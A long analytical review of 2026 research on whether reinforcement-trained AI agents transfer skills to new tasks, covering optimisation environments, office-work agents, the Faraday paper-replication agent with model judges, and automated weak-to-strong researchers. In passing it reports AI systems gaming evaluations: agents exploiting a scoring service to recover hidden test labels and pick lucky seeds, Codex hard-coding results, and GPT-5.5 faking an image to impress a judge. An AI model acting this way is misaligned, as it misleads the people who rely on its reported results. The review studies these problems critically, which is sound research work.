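*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for transfer. Its pipeline starts with a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order each day, and solves it with a standard algorithm. A language model then turns the problem into a realistic scenario with tools. The agent doesn't see all the numbers, so it has to use some of its actions to uncover them (probing). It also has to make decisions that limit its later choices.

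Because the solution exists before the scenario does, the grader needs no model to judge the result. If u is the value the agent achieves, u₀ the value from a simple default strategy and u* the best possible value with full information, the score is

(u − u₀) / (u* − u₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with RL on 2,200 environments from three problem families (inventory, delivery routing and negotiation). They then tested it on 100 new environments from each of those families and from eight others. They classed other optimisation problems as near, and families with a different decision structure or a limit on probing as far. The last column below gives each gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the base score.

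| Distance from training | Families | Base | Trained | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same families | Inventory, routing, negotiation | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 72% |
| Near | Knapsack, linear and quadratic programming | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 73% |
| Far, different decisions | Sequential stopping, sequential search | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 36% |
| Far, limited probing | Facility location, two kinds of scheduling | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 29% |

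The near families gained slightly more than the training families, partly because they started lower. As a share of the possible gain, the two are almost equal, and the far families are still well behind. Some of that shortfall may come from the scoring, because u* in sequential stopping and search is calculated with hindsight that no agent has, so no agent can score perfectly however well the skill transfers. The average gain of 0.24 combines a gain of 0.42 in stopping with one of only 0.07 in search.

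The base model could already do the mathematics, so training mostly taught it to manage a long task. Before training, it averaged 0.962 on five optimisation families when the prompt contained the whole problem, but only 0.204 on the interactive versions. Giving it all the hidden numbers raised the interactive average only to 0.231. In one knapsack task, where an agent chooses items within a budget, the base model planned each period separately and spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three of seven periods. The trained model planned all seven together and got a perfect score. Planning all periods together works on most problems with a shared budget, which would explain why the near families improved so much, but it is less useful for deciding when another costly inspection is worthwhile.

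The team also used three outside benchmarks. On ten groups of tasks from BFCL V4, a test of calling software functions correctly, the average rose from 61.25 to 64.08, or 2.84 points before rounding. Eight groups improved and two stayed the same. The largest gain, 6.25 points, was in a group whose scores are all multiples of 1/48, so it is probably three answers out of 48. In *SEAL* (2026), which used older Qwen2.5 models, ordinary RL on an earlier version of BFCL raised held-out averages by about one point.

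On 20 travel-planning tasks, the score rose from 0.700 to 0.794. In a simulated online shop that runs for 365 days, the final balance, averaged over five runs, rose from 54,294 to 182,844. The shop result is impressive because those runs took over 1,000 turns, while the generated tasks averaged about 60. But running a shop is fairly similar to managing inventory, and many of the same researchers built the shop benchmark.

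Unusually, Shen and colleagues also controlled for the effect of RL itself. They trained the same base model on 2,200 environments from another pipeline, EnvScaler, with the same algorithm and number of steps. That model improved at travel planning, but its BFCL average fell to 58.56 and its shop balance stayed close to the base model's. So the choice of training environments probably mattered, although with only one training run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

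Grouping tests by their distance from the training environment is more informative than reporting one held-out average, which depends on how many near and far tests it includes. *LatentGym* (2026) groups its tests in a similar way, first changing a hidden property of a familiar environment and then the whole environment. Its trained models finished with higher rewards than the base model in five of six environments in the first test and all four in the second. "Distance" is only a loose metaphor, though. A real distance would be the same in both directions, but between SearchQA and WebShop the 7B model gained 18.48 points in one direction and 2.09 in the other. Researchers also have to decide which tests count as near, and that decision is more convincing if they make it before seeing the scores.

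### From office work to software repair

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an agent on office work improves its performance in other jobs, including software engineering. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and similar tools. They first used SFT on 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, then RL on the same tasks. The table gives percentage scores.

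| Test | Type of work | Base | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training-style tasks | Office work | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calling | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

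The largest gain on an outside benchmark is on Toolathlon, which overlaps most with the training. The training tasks were partly inspired by Toolathlon and reused some of its tools, and the team considered Toolathlon results when choosing the base model and the teacher. SWE-Bench Pro is a better test of transfer to unfamiliar kinds of tasks, because the training included no software engineering. If both SWE-Bench Pro scores cover the 731 tasks that the team compared in detail, the 5.8-point gain is about 2.6 standard errors, so a lucky set of tasks is unlikely to explain it. However, the team did only one full training run, and repeating it could give a different result.

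The trained model also tested its work more often and wrote smaller repairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average repair fell from 416 added lines of code to 112. These habits are useful in any software project, but the reward did not target them. The model may have picked them up from Kimi K2.6 during SFT, since imitating a stronger agent's office work could also teach how it checks results in general. Mehta and colleagues did not test the SFT and RL stages separately.

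Some of the gain may also come from greater persistence, which the reward encouraged directly. For a run that met less than half of the grading criteria, the reward could not fall below

e = 0.05 × min(n, 6) + 0.05 for finishing normally + 0.05 for using more than three different tools,

where n is the number of tool calls. A run that achieved nothing could therefore earn 0.40. The team did not train a comparison model without this minimum.

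All the researchers work at Surge AI, which supplies training data and RL environments to AI developers, according to AI Engineer's *Surge AI* profile. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of training is useful beyond its own tasks. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

An earlier Surge study makes it less likely that imitating a teacher explains all of the transfer. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM 4.6 with RL alone on 1,000 customer support tasks at a fictional computer parts shop. The model's success rate on held-out tasks from the same shop rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Its scores on outside benchmarks rose by 2.0 to 7.4 points, with the largest gain on another retail customer service test. On Toolathlon, its average score over three runs rose from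 18.8% to 25.6%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

The team suggests that the quality, diversity and realism of the environment produced this transfer, but it did not train on a less realistic version for comparison. Other results make realism look less important. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, reduced performance elsewhere less than training on ALFWorld's household chores did. In *PhantomEnvironments*, training in entirely fictional worlds often produced better results on newer search benchmarks than training on real-world data did.

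## Faraday: trained on machine learning papers, tested on papers from other sciences

Surge AI's office-work agents improved on outside benchmarks that had their own graders. Faraday, a research agent from the company Inherent, was tested on new scientific subjects, but with the same grader that had supplied its training rewards. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday to replicate figures from machine learning papers. They then tested it on "AI-for-science" papers, which apply machine learning to subjects such as weather forecasting, chemistry and materials science. On both sets of papers, it beat two frontier models more often than not.

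### Replicating a missing figure

In each task, the agent gets a published paper with one results figure removed, and is given that figure's caption. It has an hour and one-seventh of an H200 GPU to run the experiment, redraw the figure and write up what it did. Many of the original experiments used far more computing power, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim. The rules forbid downloading the paper, using code derived from it or making up data.

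Falck and colleagues call this collection of 310 tasks, drawn from 100 well-known papers, Replica. The 242 training tasks use machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks use AI-for-science papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro found and removed the figures, and the team checked every task by hand.

Faraday is Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, after RL on the training tasks. As instructed, it plans experiments and interprets results but delegates all programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs GPT-5.5. By one estimate, GPT-5.5 has five trillion parameters.

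One training task shows how this division of labour can work. The agent has to show that a small recurrent network can learn to produce regular pulses. When the network failed to learn at first, Codex tried to build it by hand instead of training it. Faraday stopped Codex and found a training recipe that worked. Working alone, Codex used the starting weights and extra training objectives to push the network towards the right behaviour, then picked a checkpoint that showed the desired result.

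### A rubric, a judge and credit for each turn

A program can't easily judge whether a scaled-down experiment is faithful to the original, so Replica uses language models as graders. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, which keeps the rubric focused on the paper's claim instead of details such as axis ranges. The criteria are how closely the new figure matches the original, how well it supports the claim, whether the experiment implements what the paper describes, how well the agent used its compute budget, and whether it acted honestly.

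For example, one rubric covers a figure that compares two designs of recurrent network. An agent gets no marks for implementation if it trains only one design, about half marks if it uses the same standard library network for both, and full marks only if it builds both and compares them at several settings.

GPT-5.5, again running in Codex, acts as the judge. It has ten minutes to examine the original figure, the agent's code and the full record of the attempt, and it can rerun the code. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each criterion in the rubric, which is hidden from Faraday, and the reward is the average of these scores.

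Each training step uses ten tasks with eight attempts each. As in SandMLE, an attempt's advantage, A, compares its reward with those of the other attempts at the same task. RL normally applies the same A to every token in an attempt, including the tokens in turns that achieved nothing. Late in Faraday's training, the judge also gave each turn k a weight uₖ, so that tokens in that turn received uₖA. The weights satisfy

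Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of tokens in turn k. This keeps the total the same while giving decisive turns more influence. If an attempt had two turns of equal length, for instance, their weights could be 1.6 and 0.4. The judge tended to give more credit to turns in the early and middle parts of an attempt, and to turns that delegated work to Codex. When the team removed these weights late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 steps.

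### Wins on training tasks and held-out tasks

Falck and colleagues gave Faraday, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex eight attempts each per task. Faraday had a higher average score than both other agents on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the AI-for-science tasks.

The 73% comes from the training tasks themselves. Falck and colleagues' breakdown of the scores covers all 242 tasks in the training set, although their term for the result, "in-distribution", could also describe new machine learning tasks. Training ran for 659 steps of ten tasks, so Faraday had practised each task about 27 times, with eight attempts each time. The main test had no held-out set of machine learning papers, so the fall from 73% to 60% could come from unfamiliar tasks, the new subjects or both.

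Sixty per cent of the 68 tasks is about 41, whereas three equally good agents would each come first on about 23, so luck on individual tasks is an unlikely explanation. Some tasks come from the same paper, which makes the evidence a little weaker than it would be with 68 separate tasks. Falck and colleagues also trained only one final model.

Faraday's average lead on held-out tasks is modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over Codex. Falck and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative improvements, but either way the lead is at most 0.08 on the judge's 0-to-1 scale.

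The comparison with the untrained model is more relevant to transfer. Before RL, Qwen3.6-27B scored lowest of all the agents. Training improved it on both the training and held-out tasks. The scaffold and the GPT-5.5 tool stayed the same and only the weights changed, so this is good evidence that something it learned carried over to the new papers.

However, the untrained model did worse with Codex as a tool than Codex did alone. Part of the gain probably came from learning to manage Codex without hindering it. Codex can't see Faraday's instructions, so Faraday has to pass on the time limit, the available hardware and any other context Codex needs. Faraday also has to leave time for the figure and the write-up, because the judge gives no credit for missing files. Comparing the share of attempts that produced both files before and after training would show how much of the gain came from just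 producing them.

### What stays the same when the subject changes

Falck and colleagues argue that Faraday can't have memorised a specialised procedure, because the held-out papers come from research areas it never trained on. They conclude that it learned a transferable way to approach replication. The results rule out memorised solutions to the training tasks as the main explanation. But Faraday could still have learned a procedure specialised to the task format, because the test tasks have the same instructions, tools, time limit, required files and grading criteria as the training tasks.

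An agent could do well on both sets by learning to repeat experiments, include every panel of the figure and explain each simplification. For example, one held-out figure shows that models predict the forces on atoms better when they train on more data. Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each data size and showed the spread, while the best Codex attempt ran it once. Repeating experiments is good science, but this judge rewards it in any subject. A general habit of repeating experiments wouldn't produce the other difference on this task. Faraday trained the model on low-temperature data and tested it at high temperature, as the original paper did. Codex labelled its figure as showing this test but never varied the temperature.

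The change of subject is also smaller than it sounds. The test papers include GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. Replicating such papers often means preparing data, training or running a model and plotting its errors, as it does in machine learning. *ReplicationBench* (2025) would be a more demanding test. Its 111 tasks come from 20 astrophysics papers, and it grades the final results directly instead of using a rubric, so both the subject and the grader would be new. Falck and colleagues suggest *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) as a future test. It covers machine learning papers, but the agent has to replicate a paper's main contributions instead of one figure.

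The scores on individual criteria also only partly support the claim that Faraday is a more rigorous scientist. On the training tasks, its lead was mainly in the depth of its experiments, support for the paper's claim and resemblance to the original figure. It was roughly level with Claude on honesty and on implementing the paper's method. Falck and colleagues give examples of Faraday running a real experiment where another agent hard-coded the result, but they chose them from the tasks with the largest gaps in score.

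### How often people agree with the judge

The same judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so Faraday may have learned preferences that human researchers don't share. Falck and colleagues checked the judge in two studies against people who had a PhD or were working on one.

In the first study, 19 people produced 76 rankings, each covering six attempts at one task, without knowing which agent had made which attempt. The team compared these rankings with those of the rubric judge and of a baseline judge, which used the same model but no task-specific rubric. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

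τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Identical rankings have τ = 1 and reversed rankings have τ = −1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2, shown in the last column below.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the baseline judge | 0.46 | 73% |
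| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | 60% |
| Baseline judge and people | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge is consistent, which makes it a convenient source of rewards. But it orders pairs the same way people do only about 60% of the time, and random ordering would give 50%. If its consistent preferences differ from people's, RL will still train the agent to score well with the judge.

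The judge's agreement with people can also exceed the agreement between two people. Each person's ranking contains some individual error, so a judge that captured their shared view perfectly should agree with each of them more than they agree with each other.

The choice of tasks probably made agreement look lower than it usually is. The team picked ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly. When the judges order a pair differently, at least one of them must disagree with any given person. On those disputed pairs, people agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which is not significantly more than half (p = 0.109). Falck and colleagues' conclusion that the rubric judge "reliably captures human taste" is too strong for these results. All ten tasks also come from the training set, so the study doesn't measure the judge's agreement with people on AI-for-science papers.

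The second study tested whether people agreed with the judge when it strongly favoured Faraday. Eleven people made 41 rankings, each comparing one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude and one by Codex. They put Faraday first in 29 rankings, compared with about 14 expected by chance. They preferred it to Claude in 80% of rankings and to Codex in 88%.

These figures are high, but the team used only sets of attempts in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. That margin is at least two and a half times Faraday's average lead on the held-out tasks. People might have disagreed with the judge about Faraday's smaller leads, or preferred Faraday in some cases where the judge scored it lower. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

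A study that could show this would be fairly cheap. At the £150 per ranking the team paid, one ranking of randomly chosen attempts for each of the 68 held-out tasks would cost about £10,000 before bonuses. The share of people preferring Faraday to Codex would have a standard error of about six percentage points, small enough to detect a clear preference but not a slight one.

Falck and colleagues also asked authors from four of the original papers to comment on Faraday's work. The comments included praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and a remark that the chosen problem was "probably too easy". These authors know the experiments well, which makes their comments useful, but they didn't compare Faraday with the other agents.

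GPT-5.5 both judges the attempts and writes Faraday's code. If it favours its own code, Faraday would have an advantage over Claude, but Codex would have the same advantage, so this bias wouldn't explain Faraday's lead over Codex.

A judge that sees only the finished output can also miss deception. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture, while its 3D model was crude. Faraday's judge can inspect the underlying work, which should make such deception easier to catch. The Center for AI Safety also built a model judge, but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

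### Giving Codex a better prompt

Faraday had thousands of attempts to learn what the judge rewards, while Claude and Codex had none. To test whether better instructions could close the gap, Falck and colleagues optimised Codex's prompt over 24 rounds. In each round, Codex made eight attempts at each of ten training tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote the prompt using all the attempts so far and the judge's feedback. The final prompt improved Codex's score only slightly.

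This helps check whether Faraday had only learned to satisfy the grader. The final prompt contains detailed advice on error bars, missing panels and contradictions between the write-up and the code. If Faraday's lead came from a few simple rules like these, Codex should have come much closer to Faraday's score.

But an agent given a rule may not follow it. According to the final prompt, agents most often ignored the rule to use the full hour, and they often submitted with more than 40 minutes left. RL may have given Faraday a persistence that instructions could not give Codex. A simple test would be to run Codex in a scaffold that keeps prompting it for improvements until the hour ends, as AIDE does in Kaggle competitions.

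The comparison also averages over all 310 tasks, including the 78% that Faraday had trained on. A separate result for the 68 held-out tasks would show more clearly whether prompting could match Faraday's gain on tasks it had not trained on.

### Altered claims and datasets

Falck and colleagues next tested Faraday on experiments that differ from the published ones. They chose ten papers at random, five from the training set and five from the test set, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write two variants of a figure from each. One variant kept the paper's claim but used a different dataset or environment. The other kept the setting but changed the claim, usually by reversing it. Opus also rewrote the paper's text and the figure to match. Faraday scored higher than Codex on 19 of the 20 variants.

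A result this lopsided is very unlikely to be luck, and it makes recall of the exact published figure a poor explanation for Faraday's lead. Recall could still help with some of the new datasets. For instance, one variant tests Adam, a standard training algorithm, on pictures of clothing instead of handwritten digits, and machine learning tutorials often use both datasets.

The reversed claims are harder to interpret because many of them are probably false. One original paper found that pretraining helps a model predict the properties of crystals, and the variant claims that pretraining makes the predictions worse. If the original finding is correct, a fair experiment should contradict the rewritten figure. An agent could earn marks by reporting the contradiction, or by finding an unusual setup that makes the false claim look true. The judge's scores alone don't show which Faraday did.

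Falck and colleagues say that Faraday innovates better than a frontier model "in a weak sense", but they acknowledge that they never checked the judge's verdicts against people's on these altered tasks. They also did not test the untrained model on them, so the 19 wins don't measure what training added. Researchers could usefully read the attempts at the reversed claims and record whether each agent accurately reported what its experiment found.

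### Larger experiments and a stronger coding tool

Faraday trained only on experiments of up to an hour, so Falck and colleagues also gave it enough resources to repeat some experiments at full size. It had up to eight hours and eight B300 GPUs for each of eight new tasks. Faraday scored higher than Claude on average and on five of the eight tasks.

The result suggests that Faraday can still work well with much longer experiments, but it is only weak evidence that Faraday handles them better than Claude. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still get at least five wins 36% of the time. Each agent also made only one attempt per task, and the team had not checked the judge against human judgments at this scale.

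In another test, the team used an earlier version of Faraday that had trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as its coding model. Switching to GPT-5.5 improved its scores on held-out tasks without further training. Faraday could therefore benefit from a coding model it hadn't trained with, which is useful because coding models improve quickly. However, a stronger coding model would probably help the untrained version too. Testing the trained and untrained versions with both coding models would show whether training had taught Faraday to make better use of the stronger one.

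### Contamination and the age of a paper

The base model and the coding tool were probably both trained on many of the papers in Replica. Falck and colleagues accept this in an appendix, but argue that it matters little because the task measures the process of replication. They say no model can have been trained on the full record of how the original researchers produced a figure, because nobody kept one. Agents also have to work with different time limits and hardware.

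This is an argument, and the appendix doesn't measure how much contamination affects the scores. Famous methods such as Adam and dropout have many public implementations, from which a model can learn how to reproduce a result even if the original researchers' records no longer exist. Knowing what the figure should look like also helps an agent notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Codex has the same knowledge when it works alone, but as with SandMLE, training may have made Faraday better at using that knowledge.

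Every agent scores lower on newer papers, which could be a sign of contamination. Falck and colleagues offer two explanations. Newer papers may be harder because the pretraining data contained less about them. Their experiments also tend to use more computing power, so the agent has to find a suitable way to shrink them. Comparing old and new papers whose experiments use similar computing power would help to separate these explanations, as would comparing models trained before and after a paper appeared.

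The untrained model's scores fall fastest as papers get more recent. In a blog post also called *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Inherent, 2026), the company says that Faraday struggles less with recent research and is applying its skills to work that the base model had not seen in pretraining. But Falck and colleagues' analysis by year uses only papers from the training set, so Faraday had practised replicating figures from the recent papers during RL, even if the base model had never seen them. The held-out papers run from 2012 to 2026, so repeating the analysis on them would test Inherent's claim more fairly.

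## Automated weak-to-strong researchers: methods found on one dataset and tried on others

The tests of Faraday measured how its new weights performed on new papers. Researchers can also test whether an agent's discovery, such as a new way to train models, works on other data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of Claude agents develop training methods on one dataset, then tried a few of them on other datasets.

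### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model (the student) learns a task from a weaker model's labels. The weaker model (the teacher) stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher's labels contain mistakes, so researchers look for training methods that let the student outperform the teacher.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets:

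PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the student's score after training on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct labels. If the student gets 65% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

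The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, about eight times the teacher's size. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel, each starting from a different and deliberately vague research direction, and shared their results and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. With the numbers in the example, the agents' result would be 79.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the researchers' best.

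This is a big improvement, but the comparison between agents and people isn't fair, because the researchers were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The vague starting directions also helped. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a team of agents without these directions settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline.

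One of the discovered methods, called EM posterior, scored 0.78 on the chat data. It treats each label from the teacher as evidence that could be wrong. Before any training, it asks the strong model which reply is better. It also estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, then combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on examples like this one, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The corrected probability for A is

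(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37,

so the student trains on a label that leans towards B. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to correct the labels again, and repeats this step once more.

### Mathematics, coding and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, where the student has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust a method's settings for the new data but not add or remove steps. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Anthropic describes the coding result as double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

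These are real tests of transfer, because the agents developed both methods without any feedback from the mathematics or coding data. The adjustable settings weaken the claim a little, since the results show that the best method can work on two new subjects with some tuning, not that it works unchanged. Two methods are also too few to estimate how often the agents' discoveries transfer.

Wen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the second method failed on coding because it relies heavily on the strong model's predictions before training. Those predictions were much worse for code than for mathematics.

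The production test was less successful. The team applied EM posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a different dataset of chat preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. When prompted to choose between two replies, Sonnet 4's base model showed preferences too weak to correct many labels. In the Bayes example, if the strong model gives A a 50% chance, the corrected probability is 0.7, which the teacher's label already implied, so the method changes nothing.

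Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked it only for a one-token answer, A or B, and did not let it reason first. They also conclude that the agents' methods tend to exploit structure in the particular data and models where the agents found them. Both explanations could be true. The production test used a new model, and its subject was the closest of the three to the original task. Yet it was the only test in which neither the method nor its settings produced a clear gain for chat, mathematics or code. A change of model may therefore matter more than a change of subject, though one trial can't establish that.

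It is also unclear whether the 0.97 method was tested in production. Anthropic says the production test used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method used as EM posterior, which scored well below the best.

### Shortcuts that pass an out-of-distribution test

Each subject had two test sets. One came from the same source as the training data, and the other was out of distribution, meaning it came from a different source or was harder. In mathematics, for example, the out-of-distribution set used problems from the AIME, an American school competition. This second set should identify methods that only fit quirks of the training data.

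The out-of-distribution tests did not catch the agents' shortcuts, because methods that used them also scored well there. When agents worked directly on mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could judge solutions without using the teacher. In coding, agents worked out which solutions probably came from the same model and which models were more often right.

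The likely reason is that the new test sets changed the problems but kept the patterns the shortcuts rely on. If several models attempt a competition problem, their most common answer will often be correct, as it is for an easier one. If the same models wrote the code in both test sets, a method that recognises their styles will work on both. An out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new distribution.

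This is why Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main search and saved the other two subjects for the transfer tests. They recommend that agents develop methods on several datasets at once and that researchers then test the methods on new ones.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed much of this advice in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would reduce it in a small model. They were scored on three to five benchmarks, using the geometric mean of the share of the possible improvement achieved on each. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

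For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool they had not used in choosing, which simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods improved on the untrained model for almost every fault and length of conversation, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a comparison where agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise.

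This is stronger evidence of transfer than the weak-to-strong experiment provides, because it covers ten problems and includes a test that was not used in any decision. Beating an untrained model is a fairly low bar, though. Anthropic also describes a production trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. That is much better than the Sonnet 4 result, but the agent developed its solution on the production model, so the trial did not test transfer from a small model to a large one.

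### The best of many noisy runs

Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between candidate solutions and a test set to estimate how good the chosen one is. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents could submit predictions for the test questions any number of times and receive a PGR score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

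Some agents exploited the scoring service. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the highest test score and used it to train the next generation of models. Others used the service to recover some of the hidden test labels. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified entries that relied on hacks. Limiting submissions stopped this behaviour only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours.

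Choosing the best score inflates it even if nobody cheats. Suppose a method has a true average PGR of 0.50, and scores from individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is one percentage point of accuracy in the earlier example. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected results are as follows.

| Runs tried | Expected best PGR | Expected PGR of a new run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
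| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

After 100 runs, this method would look better than a rival that had a true average of 0.55 but only one run. Repeated runs can inflate scores the same way in InnovationEval, which compares agents that had seen the answer to a research question with agents that had not.

Part of the best run's advantage may carry over to new questions, because some random seeds produce better models. The rest is luck with the particular test questions and will disappear. The method causes neither part, so someone who uses it with a new seed should expect 0.50.

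Luck on this scale can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The best method's 0.94 on mathematics also suggests that most of its gain on the chat data was real. Luck is a greater concern when the claimed improvement is small. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents' scores are biased upwards on the benchmarks the agents optimised for, since each score is the best of roughly 150 methods. With normally distributed noise, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the true score they share.

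### How far validation and test scores diverge

An agent that can't see test scores may submit the wrong solution because it has to choose by validation score. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured this effect in AIRA, the scaffold in which Zhou and colleagues later tested SandMLE. AIRA ranks its candidate programs by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest. Choosing the final program by test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search algorithm.

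That is more than the paper's main improvement on MLE-bench-Lite, from 39.6% to 47.7%. The worse of two agents could therefore score higher if only its submissions were chosen by test score.

Toledo and colleagues describe the gap as systematic overfitting, but a gap would appear even without it. Picking the program with the best test score finds good programs that validation missed, and it also favours programs that scored well by luck, as in the table of repeated runs.

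The follow-up on AIRA2 points to noise as the main cause. Hambardzumyan and colleagues first let agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores. Performance peaked and then declined as the search continued. They then split the labelled data once, hid the labels used for scoring and moved the scoring out of the agents' control. They used one tenth of the data to guide the search and a separate tenth to make the final choice.

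The decline disappeared under the new procedure. The paper reports that it added 13.0 percentile points on the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although the results table implies 15.0 and 19.7. Making the final choice with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as making it with the untouched tenth, so the agents can't have overfitted much to the search data. Choosing by test score would have added about four more percentile points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the earlier decline on lucky data splits and faulty scoring code. Their procedure fixed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

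Hiding the test labels from agents wasn't enough in the weak-to-strong experiment. AIRA2 hid labels too but, more importantly, it also had a test set whose scores never reached the agents or influenced the search. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) makes the general point that an agent repeatedly asking for scores on one validation set can adapt to its particular examples, so the agent's reported error may end up well below its error on new data.

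Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark from September 2026, also keeps validation and test scores separate. Agents work on each of its 29 tasks for 24 hours and see a validation score after every submission, but never a test score. In one of Claude Fable 5.1's runs, the hidden test score fell after a submission that had improved the validation score. Across models, the correlation between number of submissions and hidden test performance was slightly negative.

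*Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports the best medal its project ever recorded on each of the 22 MLE-bench-Lite competitions. The developers saw test grades between rounds and used them to improve the system. The paper states that these results cover the whole project and do not estimate how often a finished agent would win a medal in one attempt. They are therefore not comparable with medal rates from single runs.

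### A materials study with one final test

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research for Materials*, tested whether an agent's choices hold up on data that was not used to make them. The agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved programs that predict ten properties of materials, such as stiffness and whether a compound is a metal. Each search could change only one part of the program: the input features, the prediction model, the representation of the chemical elements or the training data. Seven searches made 701 attempts. The researchers then froze the winning code from each search and scored it once on held-out data.

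For nine of the ten properties, the version that did best during the search was also the best of the four or five finalists on the held-out data. Choosing a finalist at random would have picked the best one for about 2.3 of the ten. Excluding one tie, 67 of the 75 pairs of finalists kept the same order on the held-out data.

The exception was the energy needed to peel a single layer from a crystal, for which the held-out set had only 128 examples. New features reduced the average error from 42.85 to 38.79 during the search but raised it from 25.53 to 26.11 on the held-out data. One of the seven searches also produced a misleading average gain, which the researchers would have counted as a discovery without the final test. Its new representation of the elements reduced error by 1.4% during the search but increased it by 3.0% on the held-out data.

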